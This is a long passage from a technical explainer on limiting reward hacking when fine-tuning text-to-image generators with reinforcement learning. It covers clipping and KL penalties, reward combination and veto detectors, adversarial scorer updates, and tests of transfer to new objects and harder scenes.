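GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the measured loss in three of the four cases, but only about a third of it for Stable Diffusion on GenEval. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures per task also clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality to that of the damaged models, but they did not compare it with the starting model's. On Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard used a third of the baseline's learning rate, so smaller updates may explain some of the benefit.

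Clipping and a KL penalty can work together. In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.04 to both Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard on the text task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and GRPO-Guard did better than Flow-GRPO when both used it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

### Measuring the distance directly

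Ping and colleagues think the ratio is the wrong thing to limit, even after this repair. Each ratio depends on the random noise in one rollout, so it is a noisy estimate of how far the model has moved. If the true divergence D between the old and new bell curves is 0.5, log ρ averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one ratio in seven would fall between 0.8 and 1.2, although the model has moved equally far in every case.

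A flow model doesn't need the estimate, because D has an exact formula. It is the same kind of formula as for the KL penalty, but it compares the new network with the one that made the pictures. Their method, Flow-DPPO, blocks an update when both of these are true:

- D is already above a threshold.
- The update would move the model further away, by making a good step that has already become more probable even more so, or a bad step that has become less probable even less so.

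Updates that bring the model back always go through. When Ping and colleagues removed this exception, training collapsed.

They trained two generators on a reward that combined GenEval 2 with other scores, and measured the final KL divergence from the starting model, in thousandths:

| Method | GenEval 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Divergence | GenEval 2, FLUX.2-klein | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
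| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 3.81 | 46.8 | 0.79 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 3.33 | 49.0 | 1.01 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 2.49 | 57.7 | 0.49 |

On Stable Diffusion, Flow-DPPO scored about the same as GRPO-Guard with a quarter less drift. On FLUX.2-klein, it was clearly better on both score and drift. But with another sampler and GenEval 2 as the only reward, Flow-DPPO moved FLUX.2-klein further from its starting point than the ordinary method did, with drift of 0.68 against 0.24.

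Flow-DPPO could also train on the same batch twice and keep improving, while the methods with ordinary clipping levelled off or got worse. This is useful when generating pictures takes most of the compute. The evidence for better picture quality is weaker, since it consists of automatic scores and sample pictures.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Liu and colleagues tuned β so that the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training, using 0.04 for GenEval and text and 0.01 for PickScore. Ping and colleagues compared three strengths on FLUX.2-klein and got the best results with 0.001, which reduced early hacking of PickScore and HPS and raised the final GenEval 2 score.

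These values differ 40-fold, so a published β is only a place to start. Its effect depends on the sampler, because the noise level and step length appear in the weight. It also depends on the size of the advantages. For the six giraffe pictures, not dividing by the standard deviation of 0.344 would make the advantages about a third as large, so the same β would count about three times as much relative to them. He and colleagues left out this division in the runs that penalised every picture, so their 0.01 was probably a stronger penalty than the 0.01 of Liu and colleagues.

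A reasonable way to choose the penalty weight is to try a quarter of the published value, the value itself and four times the value in short runs. It is fairer to compare checkpoints at equal task accuracy than at equal steps, since runs with a stronger penalty will be behind. The weight to keep is the smallest one that leaves the held-out scores and the look of the pictures acceptable.

If the divergence from the reference model keeps climbing while quality falls, β is too low. If it flattens early and accuracy stalls well below the target, β is probably too high, and the options are to lower it or update the reference.

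### When to stop

Even with a penalty, the last step of a run is rarely the best one to keep. In the unpenalised text runs of Wang and colleagues, quality began to fall quickly around the middle of training, and lettering gradually came to dominate the pictures. Quality declined much more slowly in GARDO's text run. Between steps 600 and 1,400, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. Which of these two steps is better to keep depends on what the pictures are for.

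Training should stop when accuracy on unseen prompts has not risen by more than its random error over several checkpoints, because further updates mostly move the model away from its starting point. It should stop sooner if image quality falls below the limit the developer set before training. Measuring accuracy on several images per prompt is worth the extra time.

A single bad checkpoint is not a good reason to stop training, since scores fluctuate and stopping too soon leaves the model undertrained. It is safer to save checkpoints often, continue a little past the apparent peak, and have people compare the best two or three checkpoints with the starting model.

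## Changing the reward to close loopholes

If a reward for readable text gives the maximum score to a ruined picture with a readable sign, limiting how far the model moves from its starting point won't change that score. The developer can also change the reward, most simply by adding a second scorer that measures image quality.

### Adding rewards together

The usual combination is a weighted sum:

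r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

When the reward adds PickScore to text accuracy, a correct sign in a good picture scores higher than the same sign in a ruined one. But the model only has to raise the total, so it may concentrate on whichever reward is easiest to raise. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on these two rewards with Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy reached 0.91, as high as with the text reward alone, while PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the starting model's 21.70. *POCA* (2026), a study of generating text in images, reports the opposite imbalance. Its baseline weighted text accuracy, CLIP and HPS equally, and the trained model did well only on HPS.

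Differences in scale can let one reward dominate the total. The six giraffe pictures' scores under the counting rule have a standard deviation of 0.344. If their HPS scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, the count would influence an equally weighted total about 34 times as strongly as HPS.

A common remedy is to normalise each reward before adding it, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This also fixes a less obvious problem, which Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, attribute to the usual order of adding first and normalising afterwards. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes and a sign, with an all-or-nothing reward for each, and the model makes two pictures:

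| Second picture gets right | Totals | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giraffes only | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| The giraffes and the sign | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

In each case, the first picture gets both wrong. Adding the rewards before normalising gives the fully correct picture no more credit than the half-correct one, while normalising before adding gives it twice as much.

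Wang and colleagues avoid the sum altogether in PromptRL. They tag each training prompt with a single reward, so object prompts use only GenEval's checks and sign prompts use only text accuracy. One model trained on all three rewards came close to three models that each specialised in one:

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
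| One model for all three | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

So one model can learn several tasks with a small loss in performance. This is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because no picture has to satisfy two rewards at once. The reward for a sign prompt still doesn't penalize a blurred street, although practice on the PickScore prompts may improve the model's pictures in general.

Even a well-balanced sum of rewards covers only what its scorers measure. When Hong and colleagues trained with HPS and a detector, the model still produced deformed objects. McAllister and colleagues trained on PickScore, on a vision-language model's judgement of how well images matched their prompts, and on a combination of the two. They found that Flow-GRPO eventually introduced grid-like patterns that came and went during training.

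### Different weights at different steps

A fixed weight gives each reward the same influence at every denoising step. This wastes some of the feedback, since in an image of giraffes, their number is settled early and the texture of their coats late. ReCAST, by Chen and colleagues, varies the weights during denoising, but keeps each reward's average weight at the value the developer chose and makes the weights at each step add up to 1. For example, a counting reward and an aesthetic reward with equal average weights could have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first half of the steps and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second.

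To set the weights, Chen and colleagues take pictures from a stronger generator and add different amounts of noise. The current model then denoises each picture, and they measure how much of the original score it keeps. If a picture keeps its counting score even after heavy noise, the count depends mainly on the layout, and the counting reward gets more weight in the early steps.

The ReCAST experiments used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two sets of four rewards, with five choices of overall weights for each set. ReCAST improved the training rewards for one set and matched them for the other, and scores from every held-out judge improved for both. The idea suits hand-written rules for counts and positions, but it doesn't add anything the rewards fail to measure.

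### A scorer for visible defects

Most quality scorers are poor at detecting deformed objects, so adding another one to the sum may not help. Hong and colleagues built a defect detector, ArtifactReward, by changing only the instruction given to an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining it.

The first instruction was to judge whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. The model applied it to about 200 images, some clean and some defective. An automatic procedure then used the wrong answers to identify what the instruction had missed, and wrote new versions. It kept the versions whose answers best matched the labels and repeated the process. An example of the final instruction lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and makes an exception for deliberate styles and surreal content. Without that exception, the reward could penalise cartoons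 for their style.

The score comes from the model's probabilities for the two possible answers:

r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes, there are artifacts" a probability of 0.15 and "no" a probability of 0.60, the picture scores 0.80. Unlike a plain yes or no, this score can differ between two defective pictures, so training can favour the less defective one.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their earlier runs and measured realism on WISE:

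| Original reward | Janus-Pro-1B, original | With ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B, original | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The small model's realism had risen even in the original runs, which Hong and colleagues describe as reward hacking, so ArtifactReward only added to that gain. The larger model is a better test because its realism had fallen under HPS and the detector. ArtifactReward reversed those losses and raised realism well above the starting model's.

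The effect on aesthetics depended on the original reward. With HPS, the small model lost some of its aesthetic gain, probably because the colours became less intense. With the detector, its aesthetic score rose from 0.44 to 0.51. Prompt consistency stayed the same or improved slightly in nearly every run, so the gain in realism didn't come from ignoring the prompt.

GPT-4o gave all these scores, and it may miss some of the same defects as the vision-language model in the reward. On a second benchmark with different judges, the gain in perceived quality was clear for HPS alone, from 0.424 to 0.446, but tiny for HPS with the detector, from 0.448 to 0.449. ArtifactReward scored the defective picture higher in 39 of the 202 test pairs. A long training run could teach a model to make the kinds of defects that ArtifactReward misses.

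### Retraining the scorer during the run

A fixed scorer has the same weaknesses throughout training. In Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues keep updating the scorer so that an exploit stops working once the generator has found it. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator trained to fool a second network.

The method needs reference images that show what good results look like. When PickScore is the reward, the program compares the average score of the generated pictures with that of the references. If the generated pictures score higher, Mao and colleagues treat it as a sign of possible reward hacking. They then train the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart, using the loss

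L = −log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the scorer's output between 0 and 1. If a reference gets 0.6 and a generated picture gets 0.8, the loss is 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12. If the scorer learns to give them 0.8 and 0.2, the loss drops to 0.45. The generator then has to earn its reward from the corrected scorer.

Adv-GRPO kept almost all of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore, and experts preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons between the two. Its image quality was still worse than the starting model's, however. The generated pictures also scored higher than the references throughout training, so the scorer apparently never caught up with the generator.

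A hand-written rule has no weights to retrain. For text and GenEval rewards, Mao and colleagues therefore leave the rule alone and add a comparison with a reference image:

r = λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × CLIP similarity to the reference

On the text task, this model matched the accuracy of Flow-GRPO's, at 0.91, and experts preferred its aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Against the starting model, it won 77.6% of comparisons for prompt match but did slightly worse on aesthetics. This improves on the plain text rule, but CLIP similarity is a coarse measure, and a picture with an extra finger could still score as very similar to its reference.

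Another version drops the original reward and learns a new one from DINOv2, a vision network trained without human labels. Mao and colleagues leave DINOv2 unchanged and train a small classifier on top of it to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The classifier takes the whole image and random patches as input, so it can respond to composition and texture. Experts preferred the aesthetics of the generator trained with this reward 72.4% of the time when comparing it with the starting model. However, the generator learned much less about the task, and its GenEval score rose only from 0.61 to 0.69.

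The reference images largely determine the result. Mao and colleagues generated eight per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger model, so their generator learned to resemble Qwen-Image rather than photographs. When they used anime pictures, it learned an anime style. A developer who wants realism should presumably use photographs, and may not need many, since the DINOv2 version reached the same similarity to the references with 200 of them as with the full set.

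### Checking for missing and unwanted content

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, combines three rewards and adds safeguards against specific exploits. The main experiments fine-tune FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, using DiffusionNFT.

The preference reward is a vision-language model that Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which models made them. They slightly altered the brightness, colour and noise of the training pictures so that the reward model would depend less on such details. They also repeated the experiments with PickScore instead of this model.

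The faithfulness reward checks whether everything in the prompt is present. Gemini turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions in advance, and a smaller model answers them during training. Some questions depend on others. For example, a prompt for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys produces 16 questions. If the skulls are missing, the questions about their size and their place in the mandala also count as failures, so the picture scores 13 out of 16, or 0.81.

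When trained on this reward alone, the model won only 36.6% of comparisons with the starting model, because it washed out detail and dropped requested styles and scenery. When trained on preference alone, it won 50.7%, no better than the starting model. Combining the two rewards raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the model began adding objects to make the requested content easier to recognise. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam above a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

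The constraint reward therefore checks for things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. Applying it to every prompt caused a different problem, because the model removed harmless details and sometimes left a blank white background. Ban and colleagues had Gemini sort the prompts by how much freedom they leave:

| Type | Example | Constraint reward |
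|---|---|---|
| Strict | A pixel-art spaceship with no background | On |
| Neutral | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named landmarks | Off |
| Open | A cat in red moccasins | Off |

About 31% of the training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched Gemini's 89.5% of the time.

Ban and colleagues normalise each reward and add them with equal weights. They use the average and standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each prompt's group, to avoid magnifying tiny differences. For example, if HPS were the preference reward and had a standard deviation of 0.01 across the batch, two pictures of a car park whose HPS scores differed by 0.001 would get normalised scores only 0.1 apart.

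### Detectors that can only cancel a reward

Ban and colleagues trained a first model on these three rewards, examined 205 of its failures, and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, for example on a napkin, and it replaced requested illustration styles with cinematic photorealism.

Each exploit has its own detector. The text detector checks a single picture for garbled or repeated text. The style detector compares a picture with the starting model's picture for the same prompt and identifies which is more photorealistic. It runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography, and it compares each pair in both orders.

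The obvious way to use a detector is to add a reward for pictures that pass. But a dull, empty picture can pass both checks easily, so this gives the model another score to exploit. Ban and colleagues use the detectors as a veto instead:

new preference score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a picture with garbled text has a preference score of 1.2, the veto subtracts 1.2 and leaves 0. If its score is −0.5, max(z, 0) is 0, so the score doesn't change. A picture without garbled text keeps its original score.

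The veto works because advantages compare pictures made from the same prompt. Suppose four such pictures have preference scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. Their average is 0.5, so the first is 0.7 above it. If the first has garbled text, the veto sets its score to 0 and the average falls to 0.2. The picture is now 0.2 below average, so training makes it less likely.

The veto applies only to scores above the batch average, so it misses exploits when all of a prompt's pictures score below that average. If the four scores were −0.5, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.2, the first picture would be 0.4 above its group's average. The veto would not change its score even if it contained garbled text, and training would still make the picture more likely. Subtracting the group's average before applying the veto would fix this. The veto also does not change the faithfulness reward, so a picture with an exploit can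 still do well if it contains everything in the prompt.

The same idea could work with a hand-written rule. For instance, a detector for blurred backgrounds could cancel the positive advantage that a picture earns for a correctly written sign. A detector that is too strict would remove most of the incentive to write correctly, so it would be worth checking before training how many correct pictures it rejects.

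### What each part contributed

Each model competed against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts from Arena users, so 50% means no improvement. Gemini and GPT-5.4 judged the pictures separately:

| Training reward | Wins according to Gemini | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
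| All three, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| All three, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| As above, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| As above, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The veto clearly beat the added reward, with a win rate of 63.5% against 52.6%. But it didn't beat using no detectors, which had a win rate of 64.2%, probably because the detectors fixed some pictures and made others worse. The model without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the model with the veto on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. The model without detectors won more often through composition and style, and the model with the veto through faithfulness and clean text.

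Ban and colleagues then averaged the two models. They had trained only LoRA weights in both runs, so they averaged those weights and trained no further. The averaged model had a win rate of 66.0% according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave only 64.4% with Gemini, which suggests that the different rewards helped. The gain was larger using PickScore, with a win rate of 62.6% for the averaged model, compared with 58.1% and 57.1% for the two original models.

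Ban and colleagues also tried the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which alternates between preference scores, GenEval and text over five stages. Its win rate was only 29.0%. Some of the stages used simple benchmark prompts, while the comparison used detailed requests from real users, so the result is weak evidence of how well the recipe works on counts and positions.

In votes on Arena, the original FLUX.2-dev had an Elo rating of 1133 and the averaged model reached 1202. That 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The model without detectors had already reached 1190, and the final rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the remaining 12 points could be due to chance. The preference reward was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so the rating measures almost exactly what the training aimed for. It is good evidence that people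 liked the pictures more, but it doesn't measure realism separately.

These results all come from a single random seed, so differences of one or two points between rewards may not recur in another run. Ban and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 prompts, which makes the win rates slightly optimistic. On 791 other prompts, the win rate was 60.1% for the averaged model, 56.3% for the models with and without the veto, and 46.7% for the model with the added detector reward. The veto therefore seems reliably better than the added reward, but it is less certain that the detectors help.

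The detectors also catch only exploits that someone has already found. Another generator or a longer run may produce different exploits, and the developer would then have to examine the new failures and write detectors for them.

On Ideogram 4, a generator known for its text, Ban and colleagues saw no clear exploits and used no detectors. Training did damage the text, however, so they added a text reward. A vision-language model transcribes the picture without seeing the prompt, and each requested phrase then gets

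r = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × string similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

A sign that reads "OPEN DALY" instead of "OPEN DAILY" fails the exact match but gets one of the two words right. If the string similarity is 0.9, it scores 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37, compared with the 0.9 that the edit-distance rule in *Flow-GRPO* would give. The lower score seems more sensible, because one wrong letter spoils a sign for most purposes. The model trained with this reward included won 55.3% of comparisons with the original, while the model trained without the constraint reward won 40.1%.

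### A production system

Commercial developers combine rewards in a similar way. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use three fine-tuned vision-language models to score generated pictures. One judges how well the picture matches the prompt, another judges aesthetics and texture, and the third checks portraits for problems such as wrong finger counts and unnatural skin. The first gives a low score to any picture with missing objects or the wrong number of objects, however well it does on everything else, so the image generator can't make up for a missing object with better colours within that reward.

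Xu and colleagues trained the scorers on absolute ratings from 1 to 5 rather than on choices between two pictures. The score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each. If it gives a 4 a probability of 0.7 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the picture scores 4.3. In a visual comparison, training with this kind of scorer produced finer texture and fewer defects than training with one trained on pairs. Xu and colleagues think this is because a choice between two pictures shows which is better but not whether either is good.

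Xu and colleagues normalise each reward within a prompt's group before adding the rewards together. They give more weight to the portrait reward for portraits, and to prompt match for prompts with text. Normalising within a group can magnify negligible differences, but before training they also remove prompts whose pictures all get similar scores, which should exclude many of the worst cases.

Changing the reward was not enough to prevent hacking. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 denoising steps, picture quality deteriorated within a few iterations. They now train on a selection of steps, mostly early ones, where the model decides the layout. How they used classifier-free guidance mattered too:

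| Guidance | Result |
|---|---|
| When generating and when updating | Unstable training, then incoherent pictures |
| Neither | Rising rewards, but the model forgot styles and the faces of celebrities |
| Only when generating | Stable training that kept these abilities |

The second row shows a risk of turning guidance off to save computation. The model had forgotten things, and the reward did not reveal the loss.

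Xu and colleagues also compared their separate specialists for generating and editing with a single model trained on both sets of rewards. The single model improved on the original, but combining the two specialists after training gave sharper pictures that matched the prompt more closely. This agrees with Ban and colleagues' averaging result, although Xu and colleagues support the comparison only with example pictures.

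The final model improved in realism as well as overall preference. Its score for real-world fidelity on the developers' benchmark rose from 47.5 to 51.8, and its Arena rating for photorealistic pictures rose by 91 points, more than its overall rating did. Both results compare the final model with the original, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the portrait reward, the choice of steps or any other single change.

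## Testing beyond the training scenes

A model can earn more reward on prompts like "a photo of four giraffes" without getting better at counting in general. It may have learned to draw four giraffes, or up to four of anything, or only to respond to that wording. To find out, developers test it on prompts that differ from the training prompts. It helps to keep four kinds of difference apart, because a model can cope with one and fail on another:

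- new objects, such as zebras after training on giraffes
- larger or harder scenes, such as six giraffes after training on two to four
- a different style or kind of prompt, such as a watercolour or a long description
- qualities that the reward never scored, such as the texture of the coats

In 2023, Black et al. reported that models trained with DDPO also improved on prompts outside the training set, including some about new animals. The rewards measured file size, attractiveness or overall match to the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about whether improvements in object counts and positions would also carry over to new prompts.

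### New objects

Liu and colleagues divided GenEval's 80 kinds of object into 60 for training and 20 for testing. The last column shows their main Flow-GRPO model, which trained without holding out any objects:

| Task | New objects, before RL | New objects, after RL | Main model, usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26% | 84% | 99% |
| Counting | 53% | 86% | 95% |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 47% | 77% | 86% |
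| Two objects | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| Colour of one object | 87% | 97% | 92% |
| One object | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 64% | 90% | 95% |

The score rose by 26 points on the new objects, compared with 32 points for the main model on the usual test, so about four fifths of the gain carried over.

The RL training didn't include these objects, but the starting model could already draw a single one of them 96% of the time. The test therefore shows that counting and placing carry over to other objects the model could draw before RL, but not whether they would carry over to an object missing from pre-training.

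Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with FUDOKI, the generator that works with discrete tokens. Its score on 20 new objects rose from 56% to 77%, about two thirds of the gain it made when no objects were held out. It improved most at positioning objects, where its score rose from 32% to 71%. RL barely improved its ability to draw the objects themselves, as the share of correct pictures of a single new object rose only from 74% to 76%.

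Both tests used the same checker as training. If a model has learned to space giraffes out so that the detector counts them separately, it can do the same with zebras. A high score on new objects is good evidence that the model didn't memorise the training objects, but it can't rule out a trick that works on the detector.

### Larger scenes

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six. The share of correct pictures rose from 13% to 48%, a large gain but still below the 95% that the main model reached on prompts for two to four objects.

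Some drop is unavoidable, since more objects give more chances for a mistake. If every object had the same independent chance of going wrong, 95% on three objects would mean about 98.3% per object and roughly 91% on five or six, but the actual result was 48%. The starting model also did worse than this calculation predicts (13% instead of 28%), so larger counts may be harder for other reasons too, but part of what the model learned is probably tied to the numbers it practised.

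Scenes of coloured shapes allow a more thorough test because a formula sets their complexity. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for 3,000 updates, each with 32 prompts and 24 images per prompt, or 2.3 million images in total. They trained one model, VVR-Easy, on their easy scenes, which have a complexity of at most 20, and another, VVR-Matched, on scenes as hard as those in their 10,000-task benchmark, VVRBench. Neither training set contained any benchmark tasks.

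| Complexity of the scene | Before RL | VVR-Easy | VVR-Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 12.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 16–21 | 1.2% | 45.5% | 59.2% |
| 21–26 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 45.6% |
| 26–31 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 38.4% |
| 31–48 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 21.8% |
| All | 2.8% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

Every scene in the three hardest groups is more complex than any VVR-Easy was trained on, but the model's accuracy on those groups still rose by 17.2, 8.3 and 1.4 points. So training on easy scenes helps with somewhat harder ones, but the benefit shrinks quickly as scenes get more complex.

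The overall score of 28.3% is higher than that of any open model in the comparison. The best open model, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19.2%, but it had no such training on shapes. GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9%.

Training on hard scenes worked much better for hard scenes and did not hurt performance on the easiest ones. This training depended on the reward giving partial credit, because the starting model solved none of the tasks in the hardest group.

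The same verifier supplied the reward and scored the benchmark, so a model could have raised its score by exploiting the verifier. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the higher score, because people also preferred VVR-Easy's pictures to the starting model's 93.3% of the time on 40 prompts about shapes.

### One constraint at a time

The VVR-Easy model got much better at meeting each constraint in hard scenes than at meeting all of them in one picture. These are the results for the hardest group:

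| Measure | Before RL | VVR-Easy | VVR-Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average partial score for counts | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Every count in the picture correct | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| Average partial score for relations | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Every relation in the picture correct | 2% | 13% | 41% |

Li and colleagues found that, across the three hardest groups, training on easy tasks closed 79% of the gap between the starting model and VVR-Matched in average count score, but only 55% of the gap in getting every count right. For relations, the corresponding figures were 64% and 46%. They conclude that a model can learn to satisfy individual constraints reliably from easy tasks, but has to learn to combine many constraints from large scenes.

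Part of this difference is simple arithmetic, however. Suppose a scene has six constraints and the chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

| Model | Chance per constraint | Chance of meeting all six |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Easy training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Hard training | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Easy training closes 81% of the gap for single constraints but only 62% for all six together, even though neither model in the example has learned anything about combining constraints. The chances of meeting each constraint multiply, so a model that is slightly less reliable on each one fails far more often on the whole picture.

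Each constraint is probably also harder to meet when combined with others. A VVR-Easy prompt never contains two relations, so training never covers, for example, putting the circles left of the squares while keeping the triangles in a row. Satisfying one relation can spoil another, and larger scenes leave less room for corrections. One could separate this effect from the drop expected from having more constraints by comparing how often a model meets all of them with the product of its pass rates for each.

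A developer should include some training scenes as large as those users will request. A good average score per constraint is not enough if the developer promises that the whole picture will be right.

### Other kinds of prompt

T2I-CompBench++ has more varied prompts than GenEval, with quite different objects and relations. Liu and colleagues and Wan and colleagues each tested their GenEval-trained model on it:

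| Category | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before | After | FUDOKI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | 0.285 | 0.545 | 0.103 | 0.279 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.216 | 0.307 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.378 | 0.437 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.464 | 0.553 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.349 | 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.430 | 0.507 |
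| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

Scores for position in the picture improved most for both models, as expected from the training prompts. Depth scores improved too, although the GenEval rule compares only two-dimensional boxes. Scores for relations that don't involve position hardly changed. Texture scores fell slightly for Stable Diffusion but rose for FUDOKI, so training on GenEval doesn't necessarily harm texture.

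Wan and colleagues, however, attribute these gains to several of the categories having prompts similar to GenEval's. Their results on DPG-Bench, which uses longer and more complex prompts, support this explanation. FUDOKI scored 77.95 before training and 77.86 after. A model can therefore improve a lot on short prompts such as "a bench left of a bear" without improving on paragraphs that describe a whole scene.

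### From coloured shapes to ordinary prompts

VVR is a harder test of transfer, since the training prompts never mention a real object. Li and colleagues compared the shape-trained models with one trained only on the edit-distance reward for text:

| Score | Before RL | VVR-Easy | VVR-Matched | Text reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.625 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.225 |
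| Text accuracy | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.962 |
| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 | 1.109 | 0.994 |
| HPSv3 | 7.69 | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.60 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.52 | 5.48 | 5.47 | 5.48 |

The text run serves as a control for VVR-Easy. It used the same generator, training method and number of updates, but its GenEval score rose by less than a point, which is within random error. VVR-Easy's 11-point gain must therefore come from what the model practised rather than from RL on a narrow task alone.

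VVR-Easy scored higher on GenEval than a model trained with GenEval 2 as the reward (0.729 against 0.688), even though GenEval 2's prompts do name real objects. Most of its lead came from position (15 points ahead) and counting (10 points ahead). On GenEval 2, the model trained with it scored higher, at 0.454 against 0.268 for VVR-Easy.

The rise in text accuracy is surprising, because none of the training scenes contained letters. Perhaps the model got better at following prompts in general. For most of the metrics, the starting model's pictures came from a different random seed, which weakens the comparison. Its evaluation also kept only average scores, so comparisons with it have no error margins.

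VVR-Matched did better than VVR-Easy on the many-part prompts of GenEval 2 but worse on GenEval, text and HPSv3. The best training scenes for hard compositions are therefore not necessarily the best for everything else. But the GenEval 2 scores come from only 80 prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

### What the human comparison measured

Three people compared pictures from VVR-Easy and the starting model without knowing which model made each picture. They judged pictures for 40 prompts about shapes and 160 other prompts, and could declare a tie. On the 160 other prompts, VVR-Easy won 71.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of 65.9% to 77.1%.

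Each person's judgment counts as 1 if the trained model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. A prompt's score is the average over the three people, so if two choose the trained model and the third declares a tie, the score is 0.83. The win rate is the average score over all prompts.

The interval comes from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 160 prompts at random from the original 160, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of these win rates. Two equally good models would have a win rate near 50%, which is far below the interval, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were tested.

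The interval doesn't account for the possibility that other people would have chosen differently, or that a second training run would have produced a better or worse model. Still, each of the three people preferred the trained model in every group of prompts, and when two of them both chose a picture, they agreed 83.8% of the time.

The results for the separate groups are less certain because each has only 40 prompts:

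| Prompts | Win rate of VVR-Easy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | 78.8% | 67.5–88.8% |
| DrawBench | 75.0% | 65.4–84.2% |
| Written text | 69.6% | 58.3–80.4% |
| GenEval | 62.9% | 50.4–75.0% |

The DrawBench result is the most encouraging, since the prompts are varied and have little in common with coloured shapes. But Li and colleagues asked people which picture they preferred for the prompt, so people could have chosen a picture with the right number of objects even if it looked less real.

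### Qualities the reward never scored

The small falls in HPS v2.1 and Aesthetic Score after VVR training are consistent with the flat shading of the vase, but HPSv3 rose clearly. HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 may disagree partly because Li and colleagues measured them on different collections of prompts. For HPS v2.1, they used equal numbers of prompts for anime, concept art, paintings and photographs, so three quarters of that score comes from art styles. A separate score for each style would have shown whether the losses were concentrated in one of them.

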